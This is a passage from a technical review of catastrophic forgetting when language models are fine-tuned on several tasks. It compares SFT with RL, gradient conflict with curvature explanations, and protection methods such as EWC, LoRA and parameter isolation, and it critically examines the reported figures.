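|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.1 | 34.9 | 31.0 | 15.0 |
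| SFT, mixed | 84.6 | 38.9 | 34.0 | 16.0 |
| SFT, multi-stage | 78.2 | 31.1 | 9.0 | 14.3 |
| RL, mixed | 85.2 | 43.2 | 37.0 | 15.7 |
| RL, multi-stage | 86.6 | 49.3 | 43.0 | 17.3 |

Zhu and colleagues summarise this as a 23.1% decline under multi-stage SFT and a 24.9% gain under multi-stage RL. The 23.1% figure overstates the damage because it is an average of percentage changes, and logic alone fell by 71%. The mean fall is 7.9 points, or 3.1 without logic. The drop in code is well within the margin of error.

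The logic result is also strange because logic was the last stage, after mathematics, science and code, so no later training could have made the model forget it. SFT on the logic data alone raised the score from 31 to 35, so the data can teach the skill. Perhaps the earlier stages left the model unable to benefit from the logic stage, but that would be a failure to learn rather than forgetting. In the 2023 experiment by Dong and colleagues, the skill trained last did well in every order.

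Zhu and colleagues then trained a separate copy of the model on each task and tested it on all four. The starting score in mathematics differs slightly from the one above:

| Training | Mathematics | Science | Logic | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.0 | 34.9 | 31.0 | 15.0 |
| SFT on mathematics | 84.4 | 28.0 | 15.0 | 12.4 |
| SFT on science | 74.6 | 43.5 | 10.0 | 10.5 |
| SFT on logic | 78.4 | 36.0 | 35.0 | 14.1 |
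| SFT on code | 79.6 | 38.4 | 31.0 | 15.8 |
| RL on mathematics | 85.6 | 42.5 | 33.0 | 15.6 |
| RL on science | 83.2 | 48.5 | 31.0 | 15.9 |
| RL on logic | 83.8 | 41.0 | 38.0 | 16.1 |
| RL on code | 81.6 | 38.7 | 34.0 | 17.8 |

SFT lowered scores on the other tasks by an average of 5.1 points, and most of that loss was again in logic. The drops in logic scores after training on mathematics and science account for about 60% of the net loss across the twelve comparisons. SFT on code, however, raised the science score by 3.5 points.

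The collapse is more convincing in the larger experiment, which updated all the parameters of a 7-billion-parameter model. It added two harder tests, AIME 2025 for mathematics and GPQA for science:

| Training | MATH500 | AIME | MMLU science | GPQA | Logic | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.8 | 49.2 | 51.8 | 48.5 | 62.0 | 36.5 |
| SFT, one task per model | 93.8 | 54.4 | 59.1 | 51.0 | 65.0 | 39.1 |
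| SFT, mixed | 94.6 | 53.1 | 61.7 | 52.5 | 66.0 | 40.0 |
| SFT, multi-stage | 81.4 | 38.6 | 35.3 | 39.1 | 46.0 | 29.5 |
| RL, one task per model | 94.6 | 57.1 | 63.5 | 53.0 | 68.0 | 42.3 |
| RL, mixed | 95.0 | 56.5 | 62.2 | 52.8 | 67.0 | 39.9 |
| RL, multi-stage | 95.0 | 58.2 | 65.9 | 55.6 | 66.0 | 44.2 |

Multi-stage SFT lowered all six scores, by 11.7 points on average, so the result no longer depends mainly on logic. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, scores fell by an average of 8.3 points when all parameters were updated. Logic was trained last but still ended well below its starting score in both models.

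Mixed SFT on the same tasks did not cause this damage. The mixed 7-billion model beat the SFT specialists on five of the six tests. If the tasks' gradients conflict during SFT, the conflict is evidently mild enough that training on all four tasks together still improves the model at each of them, as in the two-parameter example.

These results differ sharply from those of Lin and colleagues, who found multi-stage SFT slightly better than mixed SFT in four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. But when tasks were grouped randomly, the advantage in all four models was exactly 1.3 points on GSM8K and exactly 0.12 on the ten-point average. Independent training runs rarely agree so closely, so the contrast deserves limited weight.

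### Why Zhu and colleagues blame the gradients

To explain the difference between SFT and RL, Zhu and colleagues compared how each method had changed the parameters:

| Measurement | SFT | RL |
|---|---|---|
| Average length of the change in parameters | 7.4 | 0.03 |
| Share of parameters that changed by more than 0.00001 | 93% | About 20% |
| Size of the cosine between changes for different tasks | About 0.1 to 1 | About 0.00001 |
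| Length of the gradient of an answer's log-probability | About 7.1 | About 0.1 |
| Cosine between those gradients for different tasks | About 0.1 | About 0.001 |

Two random directions in a space of 1.5 billion dimensions typically have a cosine within about 0.00003 of zero. The changes from RL on different tasks were therefore about as unrelated as random ones, while the changes from SFT overlapped heavily. Some SFT changes, such as those for mathematics and code, pointed in opposite directions.

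Zhu and colleagues trace this to how the two methods build a gradient. SFT averages the gradients of the given answers. Their RL algorithm, GRPO, weights each of the 16 answers by its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. These weights add up to zero, so anything that all 16 gradients have in common cancels out. Suppose two answers have gradients (10, 1) and (10, −1), and weights of 1 and −1. Their weighted average is (0, 1), because the large shared part cancels out and only the small difference remains.

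They then derive an upper bound on the expected inner product between the gradients of tasks i and j:

$$|I_{\text{SFT}}(i,j)| \le M_i M_j \qquad\qquad |I_{\text{RL}}(i,j)| \le V_i V_j$$

M caps the typical length of a task's SFT gradients, and V caps how much the gradients vary among answers to the same prompt. The measured length is about 7.1 for SFT and the measured variation is about 0.01 for RL, which gives bounds of roughly 50 for SFT and 0.0001 for RL.

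### What the argument leaves out

The bound limits the size of the inner product but not its sign. It rests on the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, by which the absolute value of the inner product of any two vectors is at most the product of their lengths. The bound therefore holds whether two tasks help or harm each other. A bound of 50 for SFT allows strong interference, strong mutual benefit, or neither.

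In a supplementary derivation, Zhu and colleagues assume that each SFT gradient is the sum of a large part common to all tasks and a small task-specific part. They conclude that gradients from different tasks point in similar directions. If the task-specific part is a tenth as long as the common part, the cosine is at least 0.65. By the first-order rule, SFT on one task should then lower the loss on the others, which is hard to reconcile with the falling scores. The measured cosine of about 0.1 doesn't fit the assumption either.

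Under the first-order rule, harm should also be mutual, since g_A·g_B is the same in both directions. SFT on mathematics and SFT on code did lower each other's scores, by 2.6 and 2.4 points. But SFT on science lowered the code score by 4.5 points, while SFT on code raised the science score. Ung and colleagues found a similar asymmetry in the forgetting of safety training. Conflict may still play a part, because the rule covers only small steps from the same starting point and scores can change differently from losses, but the inner product at the start of training can't predict the damage at the end.

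Orthogonal gradients also cannot explain why RL improved tasks it did not train on. If the gradients for mathematics and science were orthogonal, RL on mathematics should have had no first-order effect on science, yet it raised the science score by 7.6 points. The model may have learned something during RL that helps on every test, such as finishing its answer within the length limit.

The size of the updates could explain much of the contrast more simply. SFT moved the parameters about 250 times as far as RL did, and a change that large can damage other skills even in an arbitrary direction. The two methods also used different learning rates (0.00001 for SFT and 0.000003 for RL) and different datasets for mathematics and code. Comparing SFT and RL updates of equal length would separate the effect of size from that of direction.

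Another experiment by Zhu and colleagues provides some evidence on this. They trained four copies of the model, one per task, and added all four sets of parameter changes to the original model. With RL and LoRA, the merged model kept 97.5% of the specialists' performance. With SFT, it kept 64.1% and did worse than the original model on all six tests.

They also averaged the changes instead of adding them, which makes the combined change a quarter of the size. The averaged SFT model did no better, at 62.2%, so damage did not simply grow with the size of the change over this range. However, even the averaged SFT change was probably about a hundred times as large as a change from RL.

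The merging experiments support the claim that RL changes for these four tasks are largely independent. In the full-parameter version, leaving out one task's changes lowered the score on that task by 7.1 points on average and raised scores on the other tasks by 0.6. But RL changes aren't always independent. When Zhu and colleagues merged their mathematics model with one trained by RL on logic games such as Sudoku, performance fell by 4.0% on mathematics and 6.0% on the games.

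An experiment on the choice of SFT data also suggests that forgetting depends on more than gradient direction. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) reports that a Qwen3 model lost 32.5 points on GSM8K after SFT on medical questions, but only 2.5 points when the training used examples with moderate gradient scores. By the end of the training sequence, GSM8K accuracy was 44.1% with ordinary training, 53.4% with randomly selected examples and 61.8% with the moderate ones. Random selection gave about half the gain, so some of the gain may come from training on less data.

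### Cosines measured in other models

Other measurements range from clear conflict to almost none, and conflict seems rare in pretraining. In *PiKE*, Li, Deng and colleagues (2025) trained a 1-billion-parameter model on six languages and a 750-million-parameter model on six kinds of English text. The cosines between gradients from different languages seldom fell below −0.1, and those between gradients from different kinds of English text stayed mostly positive. In both models the cosines began high and declined during training, so tasks may have less in common as a model learns the basics of language.

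*TFGN* (2026) reports results from further pretraining of a model with about 398 million parameters. The average absolute cosine was 0.029 between mathematics and Python, 0.048 between mathematics and prose, and 0.418 between Python and JavaScript. Because these are absolute values, they don't show whether the tasks helped or harmed each other. The model is also designed to prevent forgetting, so an ordinary model might give different results.

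The clearest conflict between task families appears in fine-tuning. *Routing Is Not Enough* (2026) reports a cosine similarity of −0.42 between the gradients for code and those for a mixture of medical and mathematical data. This was after 1,500 steps of training OLMoE-1B-7B, a model that contains many small expert networks and sends each token to a few of them. The measurement covers the LoRA parameters of one expert in one layer.

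The gradients there also differed greatly in length, at 0.43 for code and 2.13 for the other data. By the first-order rule, a joint step that weights the two gradients equally would raise the code loss, counting only the change to this expert's parameters. The cosine also just meets Yu and colleagues' condition, since −Φ is −0.39. Two of the three conditions for harmful conflict can therefore occur together in language models, but a single expert may not be typical of the whole network.

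Cai and colleagues found that the gradients for mathematics and chat often conflicted when Llama-3.1-8B was trained with reinforcement learning. The amount of conflict varied widely between modules, which are the attention blocks and other components that make up each layer.

Ding, Xiong and Yang (2026), in *Local Conflict, Targeted Repair*, provide the strongest counterexample to the idea that training on one task won't harm performance on another if their gradients are orthogonal. They trained Qwen3-4B by RL on code, mathematics, question answering and creative writing, in that order. The mathematics score rose from 59.63 to 66.49 during its own stage, then lost almost all of that gain after question answering, falling to 59.90, and fell further to 57.66 after creative writing. Yet when they trained the model on all four tasks together, the cosine between the mathematics and question-answering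 gradients stayed close to zero throughout.

Individual modules differed from the whole model, with gradients conflicting persistently in some and agreeing in others. Conflict and agreement can cancel out in the whole-model measurement because its inner product is the sum of the inner products for the modules. To first order, their effects on the loss cancel in the same way. So conflict in a few modules can't by itself explain the damage, unless the measurement from joint training misses conflict that arises during the separate stages.

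The first-order rule is also limited because a task's gradient approaches zero as training on that task converges. At the start of the next stage, its inner product with any other gradient is therefore close to zero, whatever the angle between them. Ding and colleagues conclude that much of the damage may come from curvature, which the next section covers.

Their analysis of the finished models still suggests that the direction of parameter changes matters locally. Training on a single task left 77% to 89% of the parameters almost unchanged, and different tasks mostly changed different neurons. But the model used many of the same neurons when producing answers for mathematics and question answering. In neurons that both tasks had changed substantially, the changes went in opposite directions in layers 3 to 6 and in the same direction in layers 14 to 21. For code and mathematics, which helped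 each other, the changes mostly went in the same direction.

Ding and colleagues then reversed some of the changes from the question-answering stage, selecting them by size, direction and whether both tasks used the neuron. Reversing changes within a budget of 9.8% recovered 57.4% of the lost mathematics accuracy. Because the selection combined three criteria, the experiment can't show how much of the recovery depended on direction.

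The method of measurement can also create or hide conflict. Giordani (2025), in *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, compared gradients for insecure code with those for the same code when the user had asked for it for educational purposes. In Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, the two sets of gradients were often orthogonal or opposed. But Giordani subtracted the average gradient first, which can make similar gradients look opposed. For example, the gradients (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine of 0.98. Subtracting their average, (10, 0), leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which have a cosine of −1. The comparison also covered only the parameters of the last attention projection.

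Noise pulls the measured cosine between two tasks' gradients towards zero. A gradient from a small batch contains random variation that makes it longer but, on average, adds nothing to its inner product with another task's gradient. A cosine near zero from a few examples is therefore weak evidence that the two tasks are independent.

A text's topic is a poor predictor of its gradient. Sridharan and colleagues found little correlation between how similar two instructions were in meaning and how similar their gradients were. Grouping examples under labels such as "mathematics" and "code" may therefore miss much of the conflict, since gradients can oppose each other within a group and align across groups.

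### Whether surgery helps language models

If conflict causes part of the damage in mixed training, removing it should improve the results. Cai and colleagues tested this in RL on an equal mixture of mathematics and chat. They applied surgery either to the gradient of the whole model or to each module separately, and evaluated the models on 11 tests:

| Model and method | Mathematics | Chat | All tests |
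|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, ordinary mixing | 34.1 | 23.4 | 25.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, surgery on the whole model | 37.3 | 28.5 | 30.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, surgery by module | 33.5 | 32.8 | 30.2 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, ordinary mixing | 58.9 | 38.0 | 40.4 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, surgery on the whole model | 58.7 | 49.4 | 44.2 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, surgery by module | 60.0 | 50.6 | 44.9 |

Surgery raised the overall average by about four points in both models. Applying it module by module instead of to the whole model made little difference with two tasks but more with three. When Cai and colleagues added a third task, following precise instructions, Llama's average was 27.3 with ordinary mixing, 30.3 with surgery on the whole model and 32.6 with surgery by module.

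The improvement is mostly in chat. With surgery by module, Qwen's score on AlpacaEval 2, a comparison of chatbot replies, rose from 26.2 to 59.3. That rise accounts for about two thirds of the gain in Qwen's overall average. Qwen's mathematics scores barely changed, and Llama's improved only with surgery on the whole model.

Gradient surgery also changes how much each task contributes to a step, so some of its benefit may come from balancing the tasks better. Cai and colleagues found that the gradients for mathematics and chat differed in length as well as direction. A simpler method normalises the learning signals within each task but does not remove gradient conflict. It raised Qwen's overall average to 41.9, a gain about a third as large as that from surgery by module.

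Imbalance in gradient size seems to be common when models are trained with RL on several tasks. Wu, Samanta and colleagues (2025), in *Imbalanced Gradients in RL Post-Training of Multi-Task LLMs*, found that some tasks produced much larger gradients than others and so dominated the updates. Yet some of these tasks improved much less than tasks with small gradients.

Gradient surgery changes little when gradients rarely conflict. In their pretraining experiments, Li and colleagues found that PCGrad performed much like ordinary mixing. *Do Understanding and Generation Fight?* (2026) reports the same for a model that both interprets and generates images. The gradients of the model's two tasks were almost orthogonal, so surgery barely changed them and gave results similar to plain joint training. Neither experiment covers SFT on mathematics, code and dialogue, where the evidence for conflict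 is stronger than in pretraining but still comes from a few narrow measurements.

Sridharan and colleagues avoided conflicting gradients in SFT by grouping examples with similar gradients and training a separate set of LoRA parameters on each group. This improved accuracy in mathematics, code, finance and creative writing. But separate parameters prevent every kind of interference between the groups, including any that comes from curvature, so the improvement doesn't show that conflicting gradients in particular were the problem.

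## Curvature and the protection of important parameters

At the end of training on a task, the gradient of its loss is close to zero. But a later stage of training moves the parameters through many steps, and the damage to the earlier task depends on how sharply its loss curves upwards over that distance.

### Why a finished skill is still at risk

Suppose training on task A ends at the parameters θ, and later training on task B moves them by Δ. Adding one more term to the first-order rule gives

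$$L_A(\theta + \Delta) \approx L_A(\theta) + g_A \cdot \Delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta^\top H_A\, \Delta$$

H_A is the Hessian of A's loss, a square table with one row and one column per parameter. Its entry in row i and column j gives the rate at which the slope for parameter i changes as parameter j moves. Since g_A is near zero, the increase in A's loss is roughly

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta^\top H_A\, \Delta = \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_i \sum_j H_{ij}\, \Delta_i\, \Delta_j$$

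Moving the parameters twice as far in the same direction therefore raises the loss on the earlier task four times as much, and a move of a given length raises it more in a sharply curved direction than in a flat one.

An invented model with two parameters, x and y, shows what this means for protecting a skill. Its two tasks have the losses

$$L_A = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(10(x-1)^2 + y^2\big) \qquad L_B = \tfrac{1}{2}\big((x+1)^2 + 10(y-1)^2\big)$$

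Task A's loss is lowest at (1, 0) and curves ten times as steeply along x as along y. Task B's loss is lowest at (−1, 1) and curves more steeply along y than along x.

| Training | x | y | Loss on A | Loss on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A only | 1 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| A, then B to the end | −1 | 1 | 20.5 | 0 |
| A and B together | 0.82 | 0.91 | 0.58 | 1.69 |
| A, then B with x frozen | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
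| A, then B with y frozen | −1 | 0 | 20 | 5 |

Going from A's best point to B's changes x by −2 and y by 1, so A's loss rises by ½(10 × 4 + 1 × 1) = 20.5. The change in x accounts for 20 of this increase and the change in y for only 0.5. Joint training avoids most of the damage by keeping each parameter close to the best value for the task that is more sensitive to it. Freezing x after training on A works almost as well, but freezing y leaves A's loss much higher and also stops the model from learning B properly.

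Most of the damage to A comes after the first step on B. With a learning rate of 0.1, that step moves the parameters to (0.8, 1), which cuts B's loss from 7 to 1.62 and raises A's only to 0.7. The later steps together lower B's loss by another 1.62 and raise A's by 19.8. Before the first step, A's gradient is zero, so its inner product with B's gradient is also zero. After the step, the inner product is −3.6, so measuring it at the start of the stage would miss the conflict.

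Curvature can also explain why damage is often one-sided, which the first-order rule cannot. If the model learns B first and then A, B's loss rises by 7 instead of 20.5, although the parameters move the same distance. Ung and colleagues' proposed explanation for the greater forgetting of safety training is also based on curvature.

### Whether curvature predicts forgetting in language models

In *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, Watts, Li and colleagues (2026) tested the formula on models with 20 to 150 million parameters. They rewrote the loss increase as ½‖Δ‖²κ, where ‖Δ‖ is the distance that fine-tuning moves the parameters and κ is the curvature of the pretraining loss in the direction of that move. If the formula is right, a model whose pretraining loss is flatter around its parameters should forget less, even when it learns the new task equally well.

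Pretraining with sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) is meant to produce flatter models. At each step, SAM moves the parameters slightly in the direction that raises the loss, computes the gradient there, and applies it to the original parameters. Fine-tuning a 60-million-parameter model on code raised its pretraining loss by about 0.5 after ordinary pretraining and by about 0.1 after pretraining with SAM, compared at the same loss on code. SAM also did better when the two models started from equal pretraining loss, so its advantage did not come from less thorough pretraining.

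The formula was only roughly accurate. It usually overestimated the loss after fine-tuning, and the error grew with the fine-tuning learning rate and the amount of pretraining. Watts and colleagues treat the formula as an approximate upper limit. They also measured κ directly in models fine-tuned on code and found that SAM lowered it.

Their most telling experiments involve no second task. Adding random noise to the parameters raised the pretraining loss, as did rounding them to 4 bits, a common way to shrink a model. Both changes raised the loss less in SAM models. A model can therefore lose ability just because its parameters change, even when no new task conflicts with the old one.

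The effect also appeared in OLMo-2-1B, a 1-billion-parameter model that received SAM only in a late phase of 50 billion tokens. After fine-tuning on one mathematics dataset, its average score on general tests fell 31% less than that of a model with ordinary training. The drop was 22% smaller with another mathematics dataset and 35% smaller with general instructions, but SAM did not reduce forgetting after fine-tuning on music. These results support the curvature account, but the experiments measure the loss of general abilities learned in pretraining, so they do not show how much curvature explains forgetting between fine-tuning tasks such as mathematics and dialogue.

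### Estimating curvature and elastic weight consolidation

For a model with 7 billion parameters, the Hessian has about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries, far too many to store. A common substitute is the diagonal of the Fisher information, which has one number per parameter:

$$F_{ii} = \mathbb{E}_{x}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim P_\theta(y \mid x)} \left[ \left( \frac{\partial \log P_\theta(y \mid x)}{\partial \theta_i} \right)^{2} \right]$$

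This measures how strongly a small change in parameter i would alter the probabilities the model gives to its own answers. Near a minimum, if the model fits its data well, it approximates the corresponding diagonal entry of the Hessian. It can be large even where the average gradient is zero, because it averages the squares of the gradients. For example, if two examples have gradients of 3 and −3, the average gradient is 0, but the average of the squares is 9.

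Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, turned this into the first widely used protection method for deep networks, elastic weight consolidation (EWC). They credit earlier work with similar penalties, but it was limited to small models. After training on task A, EWC records the parameters θ* and the Fisher values, and then trains on task B with the loss

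$$L(\theta) = L_B(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2} \sum_i F_i\, (\theta_i - \theta^*_i)^2$$

The penalty pulls each parameter back toward its old value, more strongly where the old task is more sensitive. In the two-parameter example, with λ = 1 and exact curvatures of 10 and 1, the penalty equals A's loss, so EWC gives the same result as joint training, without any data from A. Using a curvature of 10 for both parameters would protect A but leave B's loss at 2.9 instead of 1.69.

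Kirkpatrick and colleagues found the same contrast in practice. They trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits, scrambling the pixels in a different fixed way for each task. With ordinary training, the network forgot the earlier scramblings. A uniform penalty preserved the old task but prevented the network from learning the new one properly, while EWC allowed it to learn the new task and retain the old one. When they trained a larger network on sets of ten Atari games, it never mastered more than one game at a time with ordinary training. With EWC it learned several, though it performed worse than ten separate networks.

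They also tested whether the Fisher values identify unimportant parameters correctly. In a network trained on one game, they added noise only where it should have had no effect according to the Fisher values. The score still dropped as much as it did when they added noise to the important parameters too, but in smaller amounts. The diagonal Fisher is therefore more reliable for finding some important parameters than for showing that the rest are safe to change.

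The way the Fisher is computed also affects how well EWC works. Many programs compute it using only the dataset's correct answers instead of the model's own, and some also average the gradients over a batch before squaring them, so gradients of 3 and −3 cancel out. Van de Ven (2025) compared the options on a sequence of five image-recognition tasks in *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning*. Final accuracy was 84.9% with the exact computation, 83.4% with the batched shortcut and 69.5% without EWC. Even the batched shortcut gave most of the benefit, provided the penalty strength was tuned for it.

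### LoRA as a limit on movement

LoRA restricts how a model can move without estimating which parameters matter. It freezes each chosen weight matrix W₀, with d rows and k columns, and adds the product of two thin matrices:

$$W = W_0 + \gamma A B$$

Here A has d rows and r columns, and B has r rows and k columns. The constant γ scales the change to W, and the rank r limits how many independent directions that change can combine. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 16, training adjusts about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. But the product AB can still change every entry of W, and the method does not steer the change towards directions in which the loss on older skills is nearly flat.

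Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on Llama-2-7B in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*. After instruction training on code, the average score on three tests of common sense and science was 0.414 with full fine-tuning and 0.509 with LoRA at rank 64. LoRA learned less code than full fine-tuning at rank 64 but matched it at rank 256. After training on mathematics, LoRA's advantage on the general tests nearly disappeared, with the average falling to 0.567 with LoRA at rank 256 and 0.559 with full fine-tuning.

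The 2024 comparison used the learning rate at which each method learned the new task best. *Optimizer-Model Consistency* (Liu, Wang and Zhang, 2026) instead compared the methods across a range of learning rates and checkpoints. In GPT-2-small, for every LoRA checkpoint there was a fully fine-tuned one that had forgotten less and learned at least as much. Full fine-tuning also gave the better trade-off between learning and forgetting when Llama-2-7B was trained on mathematics. Liu, Wang and Zhang could reproduce the 2024 result by using only the learning rate that was best for learning, so the two papers do not contradict each other. Full fine-tuning can also learn less and forget less if the learning rate is lower.

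Other comparisons mostly fit this reading:

- In *Collaborative Parameter Learning* (2026), whose experiments trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on new knowledge, LoRA and full fine-tuning learned almost exactly the same number of questions and forgot similar numbers. On medical questions, LoRA learned 193 and forgot 286, and full fine-tuning learned 191 and forgot 264.
- *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports average forgetting of 19.9% with full fine-tuning and 0.6% with LoRA in BERT, an older language model. But final average accuracy was 64.5% with full fine-tuning and only 59.5% with LoRA.
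- *Are Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning Methods Really Different?* (2026) compares LoRA with five other methods that train few parameters. LoRA forgot least in 9 of 12 settings, but in one of the exceptions it had an unusually high learning rate and forgot the most.

Forgetting still depends on the direction in which the weights move, as well as the distance. *Subspace Geometry Governs Catastrophic Forgetting in Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) reports that forgetting depends on the angle between the subspaces spanned by the tasks' gradients, and that rank matters only when those subspaces are similar. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) adds a curvature-based penalty to LoRA, which improves the trade-off between learning and forgetting. This improvement suggests that low rank alone does not keep the model out of steep directions.

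Liu, Wang and Zhang also found that full fine-tuning forgot less when it used the same optimiser (the algorithm that turns gradients into parameter changes) as pretraining. They start from the same second-order term. For a change ΔW to one layer, the Fisher approximation turns it into

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\left[(\delta^\top \Delta W\, x)^2\right]$$

where x is the layer's input on pretraining text and δ is the gradient of the loss with respect to its output. A large change to the weights can therefore be cheap if it barely alters what the layer computes on such text. They argue that each optimiser leaves its own pattern in these inputs and outputs, and that updates from the same optimiser fit it better.

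### Freezing each task's core parameters

Parameter isolation takes protection further by freezing some parameters. Three recent papers apply it to mathematics, code, logic and dialogue. Wang and colleagues call their method core parameter isolation fine-tuning (CPI-FT). Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) describe a simpler version, dynamic parameter isolation, in *DPI*. Lin and colleagues propose evolving parameter isolation (EPI), which changes the frozen set during training.

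CPI-FT and DPI begin in the same way:

1. They fine-tune a separate copy of the model on each task for one pass and record how far each parameter moves. The 1% that move furthest are the task's core.
2. They measure the overlap between two cores as the number of parameters in both, divided by the number in either. This is the Jaccard index. Tasks with an overlap of at least 0.1 join the same group, and groups that share a task merge.
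3. They train on one group after another, in random order. Before each stage, they freeze the cores of all earlier groups.

CPI-FT then builds a merged model by taking the model from the last stage, overwriting each task's core with the values from that task's separate copy, and blending the remaining parameters. The merged model then goes through a short final round of staged training on a sample of each group's data. The overwriting formula does not specify how to handle a parameter that belongs to two cores.

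The scores below are for LLaMA-2-7B, except that EPI and its baselines use LLaMA-3-8B. The last two columns are grades out of 10.

| Model and method | GSM8K | CodeAlpaca | LogiQA | Alpaca | UltraChat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2, mixed training | 48.2 | 25.1 | 55.3 | 7.1 | 7.5 |
| LLaMA-2, stages by kind of task | 50.1 | 25.5 | 56.8 | 7.0 | 7.4 |
| LLaMA-2, DPI | 53.4 | 27.1 | 59.2 | 7.6 | 7.9 |
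| LLaMA-2, CPI-FT | 53.5 | 27.2 | 59.1 | 7.6 | 7.8 |
| LLaMA-3, mixed training | 55.6 | 28.3 | 60.8 | 7.8 | 8.1 |
| LLaMA-3, stages by kind of task | 57.4 | 28.7 | 62.1 | 7.7 | 8.0 |
| LLaMA-3, fixed frozen set | 59.2 | 29.4 | 63.0 | 8.1 | 8.3 |
| LLaMA-3, EPI | 61.8 | 31.2 | 65.4 | 8.4 | 8.6 |

Isolation improved every score, most of all in mathematics and logic. In the order-swap test described earlier, it reduced the drop in the mathematics score from 24.5 points to 5.7 and the drop in the Alpaca score from 16.7 to 4.8. The gain on the task learned second was only 1.2 to 1.4 points smaller.

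These papers are one line of evidence, though, not independent replications. Di Liang is an author of all three, and they share datasets and most training settings. The baseline rows in the CPI-FT and DPI papers are identical for all four base models. CPI-FT's results also mix the two methods. Its order-swap table labels the isolation method "DPI", and its comparison of staged and single-stage training gives DPI's scores instead of CPI-FT's.

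The average scores that all three papers emphasise are also hard to interpret. They are supposed to put every test on a scale from 0 to 10, but dividing the percentages by ten and averaging them gives 5.49 for mixed training of LLaMA-2-7B, while the papers report 6.58. The same calculation gives CPI-FT an advantage of 0.38 over mixed training, not the reported 0.63. A different way of normalising the scores might explain the gap, but the scores on individual tests are safer to use.

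### What the ablations show

Comparing CPI-FT with DPI effectively shows how much the merging step contributes. This step copies each specialist's core into the model and blends the rest. On LLaMA-2-7B, it added almost nothing, since no score differs by more than 0.1 between the two methods.

Wang and colleagues also ran the final training as a single mixed stage, with the same parameters frozen. The resulting model scored 51.9 on GSM8K, compared with 53.4 for the staged version and 48.2 for ordinary mixed training. Staging therefore accounts for less than a third of the gain in mathematics. Protecting skills from later stages can't explain the rest, because a single mixed stage has no later stages.

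The two-parameter example shows why this gain needs another explanation. Joint training gives the lowest possible total loss, 2.27, while freezing x gives 2.5. Freezing can improve sequential training, but it cannot produce a lower total loss than joint training run to its minimum on the same losses. Real training differs from the example because it stops early and because test scores differ from training loss. Freezing may help partly by restraining fine-tuning in general, as a lower learning rate does, and CPI-FT also includes extra training on the separate copies.

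Another experiment by Wang and colleagues suggests that the benefit of isolation depends on the amount of data. They trained on text classification, logical relations between sentences, name recognition and code. With the full data, isolation changed the four scores by between −0.3 and +0.3 points. When they cut one task's data to 10%, isolation raised that task's score by 3.8 to 5.6 points. If interference between full-sized tasks were the main problem, isolation should have helped with the full data too.

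The best share of parameters to freeze was small. For DPI, performance peaked at 0.5% to 1% of the parameters per task, in a range from 0.1% to 10%. Lin and colleagues found the same peak of 1% for EPI and for a fixed frozen set. With the fixed set in LLaMA-3-8B, the scores were:

| Share frozen | GSM8K | CodeAlpaca | LogiQA | UltraChat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 58.7 | 28.9 | 62.3 | 8.2 |
| 1% | 59.2 | 29.4 | 63.0 | 8.3 |
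| 2% | 58.4 | 28.5 | 61.8 | 7.9 |
| 5% | 56.9 | 27.6 | 60.1 | 7.6 |

They take the peak as evidence that the knowledge critical to a task sits in a very small fraction of the parameters. Differences in curvature could also explain the peak, with weaker assumptions. Suppose the frozen 1% have a hundred times the curvature of the other parameters, and all parameters would otherwise move equally far. Freezing that 1% removes about half of the damage, even though the skill depends on all the other parameters too.

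The decline at 5% counts against the idea that different tasks use separate parameters. UltraChat comes late in the sequence, and its score falls below that of mixed training even though 95% of the parameters can still be trained on it. A shortage of free parameters is an unlikely cause, because LoRA freezes all the original parameters and still learns well with a small number of added ones. It is more likely that the frozen 5% include many parameters that dialogue also needs.

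Wang and colleagues' method groups tasks with overlapping core parameters and trains them together. They write in one place that such tasks are more likely to interfere when trained together, and in another that they are likely to benefit from joint training. The second claim fits the curvature account better. If two tasks depend on the same steep parameters, freezing those parameters after the first task would stop the model from learning the second, while joint training may find values that work for both. In their ablation, an overlap threshold of 0.1 worked best, and higher thresholds, which split the tasks into more groups, did worse.

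### Moving the frozen set during training

Lin and colleagues argue that a fixed set becomes outdated because the important parameters change during fine-tuning. EPI keeps a running score for each parameter:

$$S_t = 0.99\, S_{t-1} + 0.01\, g_t^2$$

Here g_t is the parameter's gradient on the current batch. EPI rescales the scores within each layer to between 0 and 1 so that layers with large gradients don't dominate. Every 500 steps, it freezes the 1% of parameters with the highest scores in the whole model and unfreezes any that have dropped out of this group.

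As evidence of drift, they compare the frozen set at the start with later ones. The Jaccard overlap was 78.3% a quarter of the way through training and 44.7% at the end, from which they conclude that training replaced more than half of the original set. That misreads the index. For two sets of equal size with a Jaccard overlap J, the share of members in common is

$$\frac{2J}{1+J} = \frac{2 \times 0.447}{1.447} \approx 0.62$$

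So training replaced about 38% of the frozen parameters. The frozen set changed most in the layers nearest the output.

Even this 38% may reflect the change in training data, from mathematics to code, logic, instructions and dialogue, rather than drift in the importance of parameters for any one task. The overlap between the important parameters for different tasks was 0.31 for mathematics and code, 0.42 for mathematics and logic, and 0.28 for code and logic. The first and last frozen sets were slightly more alike than any of these pairs, so a change of task could account for the whole shift. Noise in the gradients would add to it. Training on a single task, with repeated estimates at each point, would show whether importance drifts.

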